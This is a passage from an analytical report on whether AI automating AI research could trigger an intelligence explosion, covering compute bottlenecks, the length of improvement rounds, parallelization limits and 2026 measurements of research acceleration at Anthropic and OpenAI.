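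OpenAI's usage suggests that the true figure is near the bottom of the range. At the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol, 5 × 10⁵ tokens of output cost $15. OpenAI reported that in August 2026 its research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, or roughly $200 per agent-workday. Some of that money pays for text that the agents read, and the comparison mixes a median with an average, but real research agents may well need ten times as much computing as estimated, which would reduce the workforce to about 2 million.

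More chips for AI researchers don't always produce more research, either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human labour on this task costs about $2,500 per 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress had roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The result comes from a single run, and later models may keep improving the training speed for longer.

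Even 200,000 expert-level researchers would be far more than any AI company employs, so labour would probably no longer be the scarcest input, and experiments might be instead. If a company had 100,000 chips for experiments, 2,000 human researchers would have 50 chips each, while 20 million AI researchers would each have about seven minutes a day on one chip.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing experiments

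Suppose a team has enough chips for ten experiments a week, and one experiment in ten leads to an improvement. The team hires many more researchers but gets no more chips. If the new researchers can predict which ideas will fail, perhaps half of the experiments will succeed, and progress will be five times as fast. Researchers and chips are then substitutes, because more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. But if nobody can tell good ideas from bad ones without testing them, the new researchers only lengthen the queue for chips. Researchers and chips are then complements, because adding researchers helps little unless the team also adds chips.

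The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this, as it did for human and AI work. The next table shows how much research output rises when the number of researchers grows and the chips stay the same, if both inputs start with equal weight.

| Number of researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
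| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

When σ is below 1, output has a limit that adding researchers cannot raise. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, applies this to the growth equation. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on whether r is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

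If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of labour in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a third is the right weight, r would have to exceed 3, and none of the central estimates for AI research is that high.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. They estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that when the relative price of computing power fell by 1 per cent, companies used about 2.58 per cent more of it per researcher. This estimate makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes.

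A second version of the analysis led to the opposite conclusion. Frontier models grew throughout the period, so near-frontier experiments had to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore measured computing power by the number of such experiments it could support. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

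Both results come from the growing share of research budgets that companies spent on computing. If computing power was getting cheaper, this suggests that companies were using it in place of researchers. If each useful experiment was getting more expensive, it suggests that they couldn't do without experiments.

Neither estimate is secure. The first falls to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, and to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, when they use only data from 2020 onwards. The second stays near or below zero in all their checks, but it depends on their weakest data. They had no record of research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

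The disagreement therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. If they do, better algorithms alone won't remove the shortage. Chan and colleagues point out that an algorithm that makes experiments more efficient makes frontier training equally more efficient, so one near-frontier experiment still takes the same share of the chips.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

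The history of pretraining gives one reason to think that experiments do have to grow. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and published estimates for the others added less than another factor of ten, so the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

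Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The biggest is the transformer, which replaced an older network design, the LSTM, after 2017. In these experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating the trend suggests that the transformer's advantage increased as training runs grew, from about 77 times at the scale of 2017 to more than 350 times at the scale of 2023.

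A better balance between model size and training data brought another 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

Past software progress may therefore have depended on growing computing power in a way that the usual measurements don't show. Suppose a series of models all use the same design, about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, and each is trained with more computing power than the last. The series would appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, even though nobody had found a new idea and its advantage over an ordinary transformer had stayed the same. Growth of this kind would inflate the estimates of r.

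A shortage of chips could also keep researchers from finding good ideas by limiting them to small tests. A method that would greatly improve a frontier model may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test, and researchers would then discard it.

The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolations across several orders of magnitude. The study did not test improvements in data, and it stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. LSTMs might scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers.

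Even if the stock of chips stayed fixed, it would still be large. If AI researchers discovered something as good as the transformer today, a frontier company could use it at today's scale and get a large gain immediately, although the gain wouldn't keep growing afterwards.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, but they question whether it had to. They illustrate the worst case with a simple model in which capability is

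C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, and raising it further does nothing. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed stock, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

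This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Efficiency has improved more slowly for small models than at the frontier. The slower pace may mean that small-scale improvements are harder to find, or only that the best-funded researchers were not looking for them.

### Ways around a shortage of experiments

The most promising way to save chips is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict how a method will work at the frontier from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do 1,000 experiments with the computing power of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it raises the ceiling only once. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep learning to predict from smaller runs, such as a ten-thousandth of the size, and so on.

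Researchers already extrapolate from small runs, but they have made expensive mistakes. An influential 2020 rule for dividing computing power between model size and data was wrong, partly because it was based on small models. Correcting it produced the 3.7-fold gain from balancing the two better. At the small scales used to derive it, the original rule had worked about as well as the corrected version.

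Better engineering can also let the same chips run more experiments. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements to inference efficiency, getting more output from the same hardware. Reducing idle time would help experiments more than it helps final training runs, which already keep their chips busier. Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates that pretraining uses 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed, which leaves room for at most a three- to sevenfold improvement. Experiments may have somewhat more room.

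The speedup from choosing experiments better is also limited. If one experiment in ten succeeds now, running only those that will succeed would make progress at most ten times as fast, unless better ideas also bring larger gains.

Some improvements need hardly any experiments. An agent can check a faster piece of chip-level code in minutes, and a mathematical proof can show that one algorithm takes fewer steps than another. Recent results in mathematics make this route more credible than it was a year ago. However, showing that a new training method will produce a more capable model usually takes a training run.

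Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on the computing power bottleneck as mixed, and data from inside OpenAI do not settle the question. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the available computing power had also grown, so the record doesn't show that agents get more out of each chip. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

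### When AI pays for its own chips

The stock of chips can grow over several years, because more capable AI can earn more money, which can buy more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

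Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to include such loops. They calculate each loop's strength, meaning how strongly an improvement feeds back into further improvement, by multiplying the elasticities along the loop and allowing for diminishing returns. Acceleration sustains itself only if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

| Loop | Strength |
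|---|---|
| Better algorithms make AI more capable, and it finds better algorithms | 0.70 |
| More capable AI raises income, which buys training compute and data, which make AI more capable | 0.20 |
| Better algorithms make AI more capable, which raises income, which buys chips for experiments and AI researchers, who find better algorithms | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.05 |

The 0.20 could arise if a 1 per cent gain in capability raised income by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more training compute and data raised capability by 0.4 per cent. In this example the software loop would fade on its own, but it accelerates once income from more capable models helps pay for chips. The training loop doesn't need new algorithms, as long as larger training runs keep producing more valuable models.

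The condition assumes that the stocks of chips and data grow in full proportion to income. This may be roughly true for a single leading company for a while, because most AI chips probably don't belong to any leading company's frontier effort, so it can grow by taking a larger share. Epoch AI notes that continued scaling would eventually require the whole build-out to accelerate, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report that it caused at least 20 American data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

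AI companies' spending also depends on investors, who have so far financed much of it. Investors' expectations can raise spending well above revenue, and a loss of confidence could cut it just as quickly.

AI can also help design better chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest that it could speed up robotics and so help automate chip production. Better chips would provide more computing power for training, experiments and AI researchers, and would make it possible to use algorithms that work best at large scale.

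Better chips have not caused an intelligence explosion so far because people did most of the research, but AI researchers that run on those chips could change that. New chips usually take years to reach data centres, so even a strong feedback loop between AI research and better hardware might speed up progress over many years without compressing years of progress into months.

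## How long each round takes

In the growth equation, each improvement to the software immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company may train a new model for months, and the old model does the research until the new one is ready. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the length of a round its generation time and shows that a finite-time singularity depends on it.

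### Why rounds would have to keep getting shorter

Ord explains the idea with a simplified version of a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems develop faster chips and then run on them. Each doubling of chip speed doubles the speed of their research, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

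In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) modeled progress with smooth equations instead of separate rounds. He assumed that computing costs halve every four years while people do the research, and every two years once AI has doubled the size of the research community. The equations reach infinity after 4.6 to 21.5 years, depending on how much people spend on AI systems that do research. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mark the point where the equations break down.

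Rounds of a fixed length can't produce a singularity, however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, a system whose capability, A, starts at 1 and improves continuously at a rate of A² a year would reach a singularity after one year. If it improved only in rounds of a fixed length, its capability would still be finite at that point.

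| How improvements arrive | A after 12 months | A after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly | Infinite | – |
| In monthly rounds | 6.9 | 5.9 million |
| In yearly rounds | 2 | 2 |

With yearly rounds, A takes five years to reach 3.3 million. With monthly rounds, A starts at about 7 and reaches nearly 6 million in half a year, so the lack of a singularity is not very reassuring.

Ord's theorem covers rounds of any length. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

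ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ grows without bound.

Infinitely many rounds have to fit into a limited time, and their gains have to add up to more than any fixed amount. To fit, the rounds have to get shorter quickly enough. It would work if the nth round took 1/2ⁿ years, but not if it took 1/n years, because those lengths add up to infinity.

| Rounds completed | Total time if the nth round takes 1/n years | Total time if the nth round takes 1/2ⁿ years |
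|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | Just under 1 year |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | Just under 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 years | Just under 1 year |

A loop that fails one condition has no singularity, however easily it meets the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in about two years, but there is no singularity. In another, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity, but only after about 100 years. The first million rounds take about 13.5 years and raise A by about 14. Whether a curve has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast capability would rise in the years people care about.

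### Explosive growth without a singularity

A measure of capability can grow at an ever-rising rate without ever becoming infinite. If it grows by 10 per cent in one month and 20 per cent in the next, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, it grows 310-fold in the first year and 81-million-fold in two years. In the power-law growth equation, however, an exponent that produces a rising growth rate also produces a singularity, meaning that the measure becomes infinite in a finite time.

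Some smooth equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, also produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, though only a narrow range of equations does so. If rounds have a minimum length, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind. Ord considers it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, so he treats this kind of growth as the default.

Doubling times can shrink even if rounds don't:

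doubling time = length of the round / log₂(improvement per round).

In Chan and colleagues' timetable for a tenfold acceleration, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about 16 days. If each new model still needs a three-month training run, it has to be about 50 times as good as the last to keep up that pace. The old model would have to find all of those improvements itself, whereas the smooth equation assumes that the AI researchers get better continuously.

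Ord describes four phases that an explosion might go through. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at the human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a limit. That limit could come from silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and it could be far below what an ideal intelligence could do.

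Growth might speed up as rounds get shorter. In a hypothetical example, each round improves the software by 50 per cent. The first round takes six months, and each later one is 10 per cent shorter, until rounds reach a minimum of one month. This happens after 17 rounds, or 50 months. The software then improves 130-fold a year, compared with 2.25-fold at the initial pace, so each year brings as much progress as six years did at that pace. Without the minimum, rounds would keep getting shorter, and the software would improve without limit within another ten months.

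If the minimum round length were three months instead of one, the pace would only double. Ord's third phase could therefore be an intelligence explosion or just a period of faster progress, depending on how short rounds can become and how much each one adds.

### How long rounds take now

The loops that improve AI run at very different speeds.

| What changes | Rough length of a round | What takes the time |
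|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Minutes to hours | Testing the new version |
| Weights, through post-training | Days to weeks | Generating attempts, scoring them and training |
| Weights, through pretraining | Three months or more | The training run |
| Stock of chips | Years | Manufacturing and construction |
| Technology for making chips | Up to decades | Developing new machines and processes |

The fastest loops change only a small part of the system. Ord expects an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. A short round is also less useful if most attempts fail. AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites another, produced a rewrite roughly every two hours, but only seven of 99 were good enough to keep, or about one every 27 hours.

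Epoch AI finds that pretraining runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The hardware loop may slow down too. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time needed to build it.

Companies are releasing models more often. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counts the main releases of seven companies and finds that they came 38 days apart on average in 2023 and 14 days apart in 2025. The first half of 2026 brought 23 releases, about one every eight days overall, or one every eight weeks per company on average.

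Companies can work on several models at once and release several versions of the same pretrained model, so these intervals are shorter than a pretraining run and are a poor measure of how long a round takes. Epoch AI also cautions that more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Releases became twice as frequent in 2025, but the frontier has advanced at a steady 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

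### Ways to shorten a round

The simplest way to avoid a long pretraining run is to keep improving the same model through post-training, and a company could fit many such rounds between two pretraining runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much a model can improve this way. They know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back an intelligence explosion.

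Faster research also gives companies a reason to shorten their training runs. A run that starts earlier has more time, but it has to use older algorithms and chips. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, a run of length T that must finish on a given date achieves an amount of training proportional to

T × e^(−gT).

For a training run that must end by a fixed date, effective compute is greatest when the run lasts T = 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and chip price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of chips 1.35-fold, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is about 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach this length around 2027.

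If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast while the chips stayed the same, g would be about 11 and the best run length would fall to roughly 33 days. This calculation assumes developers can't add new algorithms to a run that has already started. If they can, long runs are less of an obstacle.

Developers can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this trade-off to estimate how much retraining would slow recursive improvement. In its central case, software efficiency has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. Halving the training time requires one more doubling, so the whole round takes half as long after six doublings instead of five.

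The need to shorten training delays progress more when acceleration is faster. With Chan and colleagues' values, research becomes twice as fast after 2.6 doublings of software quality. Adding one doubling to shorten training raises this to 3.6 and increases the time until progress is ten times as fast from 17 months to about 23.

Retraining would cause longer delays if companies automated research suddenly, before they had shortened their training runs. Forethought simulates this case, starting with software that doubles about once a month. The table gives the time from full automation until capability reaches infinity in the simulation.

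| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Progress accelerates in every case, but retraining makes it take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the comparison between columns is more useful than the exact times. The simulation retrains the model continuously, so it has no separate rounds. If training runs had a minimum length, capability would no longer reach infinity in finite time, although it could still rise very quickly.

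### How much research can happen at once

A company could also try to save time by using more AI researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this works only up to a point. In the growth equation with a λ of 0.7, a million times as many researchers would make progress 16,000 times as fast. At that rate, three months of progress would take eight minutes, which is not believable.

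One obstacle is that some work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a new training method involves five design choices with 20 options each, and every test takes a week. A company that tests all 20 options for one choice at the same time, then moves to the next, needs 100 tests and five weeks. To finish in one week, it would have to test all 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations at once. A training run is also sequential, because each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one.

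The researchers also have to coordinate by avoiding duplicate work, learning from one another's results and combining what they find. AI agents have an advantage here because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

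In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools can coordinate. Acceleration then depends on how quickly this ceiling on coordination rises. With Chan and colleagues' values, research effort has to grow by 65 per cent for every doubling of software quality to keep the pace of progress constant. If the ceiling also doubles with each doubling of quality, it keeps up with the AI workforce and makes no difference. If it rises by 80 per cent, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it rises by 65 per cent, automation can raise the growth rate but can't keep it climbing.

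Trammell thinks past growth rates reveal little about this ceiling, because the number of researchers usually limited progress more. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. No one has done this yet, so the size of the effect is unknown. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and notes that AI researchers could also speed up progress by becoming more intelligent, which this ceiling doesn't prevent.

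### When a measure reaches infinity

So far, A has stood for capability in general, but any test of acceleration has to use a particular measure. Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system gets 90 per cent of one kind of task right and improves by two percentage points a year.

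| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 2 | 94% | 17 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column goes to infinity in a finite time, even though the system has only become perfect at one kind of task. Ord compares this to an early mathematical description of a black hole, which went to infinity at the edge only because of the coordinates physicists had chosen.

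METR's time horizon is a similar measure. It measures how long a task a model can complete, not how fast the model works, so an infinite horizon wouldn't necessarily make the rounds of improvement any shorter. A model with an infinite horizon could complete tasks like those in the test at any length without failing, but it could still be bad at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

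Even unlimited computing efficiency might not bring general ability because, as Ord points out, performance could level off in fields without verifiable rewards, however much computation a model can use.

Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale. Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but they are logarithms of a player's strength, so the odds of winning have improved exponentially. In the example with monthly growth of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, the measure grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm grows more slowly than exponentially. Taking logarithms can't create or remove a singularity, because a quantity goes to infinity exactly when its logarithm does.

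### What measurements of the loop can show

Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or exclude a singularity, because the conditions for one concern every round, including those still to come. A loop with increasing returns today may reach a minimum round length next year, and one with weak returns may later improve. Measured returns are still evidence, but they are noisy, and near the threshold small errors can reverse the forecast.

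Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These reports would help show whether rounds are getting shorter, though not how short they can get.

The process could be dangerous even if it didn't accelerate. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, three years of progress at the human pace would take less than four months, which is already an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term.

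## How strong the loop is inside AI companies in 2026

The strength of the loop depends on how much more research a company gets done when its models become slightly more capable, and on how much that extra research adds to the capability of the next model. Most of the figures that AI companies publish instead measure the amount of work the models do, which can grow greatly while progress speeds up only a little.

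### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

They set the return to research, r in the growth equation, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and chip numbers have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score. Across models trained with different amounts of computing power, the score rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase, or about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of computing power. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in computing power.

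If x is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, the condition becomes

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, or x > 0.15.

Raising a model's score by one point takes roughly a 15 per cent improvement in algorithms. That improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the company then needs about 15 per cent more research effort to keep up its pace. If the better model adds more effort than that, progress accelerates. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive to keep up the pace.

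Nobody has measured x directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a survey. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent per point. The strength of the loop is then (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

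Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also describes only people's work, but research output depends on computing power as well. On the other hand, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point has been growing.

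The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. At 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate cited, the threshold rises to 42 per cent. At tenfold a year, the highest, it falls to 7 per cent, which the loop would already exceed.

Their paper also suggests a way to estimate x without a survey. If a company spends its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. Somewhat dated estimates imply that a gain of one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If running them took a tenth of the research budget, each point would raise research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. For each point to raise it by 15 per cent, the share would have to be at least half. No company publishes this share, and budgets may lag behind models that improve quickly.

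### Code, spending and surveys

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Even if all the code were equally good, eight times as much code wouldn't mean eight times as much research, because some of it is for experiments that nobody would have bothered with when code took more work to write. If research output rose with the cube root of the amount of code, for instance, eight times the code would double it. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July, in an entry in *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The figure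 is therefore useful evidence of a speed-up, but one much smaller than eightfold.

OpenAI's account of its research acceleration, published in September, mostly measures the output and use of its agents. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, estimates from one of the account's graphs that a researcher at the 90th percentile of spending used $7,500 worth of model output a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. OpenAI presumably pays for this because it expects the work to be valuable. But spending is an input to research, and the extra output may be going to tasks that matter less.

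In a February 2026 survey on productivity, Anthropic's researchers reported a median speed-up of 2x with Opus 4.6. The average in a later survey was 4x with Mythos Preview. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the survey was informal and that heavy users were more likely to answer. An earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the true speed-up with Mythos Preview was about 1.6x.

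In its February risk report, which used such a survey, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR agreed with this conclusion, partly because of later evidence from its own tests, but said the report did not adequately support it. The survey had too few participants and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

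Even an accurate measure of how much faster people work would overstate how much AI progress speeds up, because faster researchers don't by themselves bring more experiments or larger training runs. Todd calculates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up AI progress about 1.2-fold. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace of progress.

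### METR's measurement at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

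The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR applies its conclusion only to well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

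Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

A few strong models can also change the result a great deal. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes how Anthropic calculated the trend in the spring with two starting points. If the new trend starts at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. If it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points, or 4.28-fold. At that stage, Mythos Preview could have been an outlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this is harder to believe now, because adding recent internal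 models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay finds that a sudden jump at Mythos, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before, fits the same points well.

Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted evidence may make the case stronger than the public index suggests, but METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to read it.

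A dispute over an earlier report shows how much such choices can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

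The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold if the doubling is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

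METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A simple split of the extra 0.9 in the estimate of 1.9 attributes about 0.7 to AI and about 0.2 to everything else. METR's reasons for its guess are redacted.

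Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large an effect AI must be having on researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation runs backwards from a doubled pace:

1. Capability grows through better software and larger training runs. If both used to contribute equally and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple to double the total, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2.
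2. Software progress depends on researchers and on experiments. If both matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old trend, researchers have to become 3² = 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required gain is higher still.

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. Allowing for uncertainty in the first two steps, Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be 4 to 9 times as productive at the start and perhaps 10 times as productive now. The current estimate is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, but the calculation can't be evidence for its own assumption.

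The second step is the weak one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If compute stayed on its old trend, tripling software progress would take 7.4 times as much research labour. If R&D compute also tripled relative to that trend, three times as much labour would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 per cent. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because experiments also use compute.

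The division of credit between AI and the extra chips depends partly on definitions, since AI may be the reason the chips were worth buying. But a software intelligence explosion would have to continue without extra chips. Hiring may also have contributed. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment named hiring as one of the largest factors, and another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

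### A faster pace, or a pace that keeps rising?

A doubled pace doesn't mean that the loop has reached the threshold. Suppose a company keeps adding staff and chips at its old rate, and that its loop has a constant strength s, meaning the product of the three factors. For every unit of progress the outside inputs bring, better AI adds s units, which add another s², and so on. With a return to research of 1, the pace eventually settles at

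1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

times what it would be without the loop.

| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| Above 1 | Keeps rising |

METR's result is therefore roughly what a loop of half the required strength would produce. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubled pace on its way up, so we can't tell from this figure alone which kind of loop this is. A further rise in pace wouldn't settle it either. If the loop's strength grew from 0.5 to 0.8, the pace would climb from 2 to 5 times its old level, but it would still fall if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

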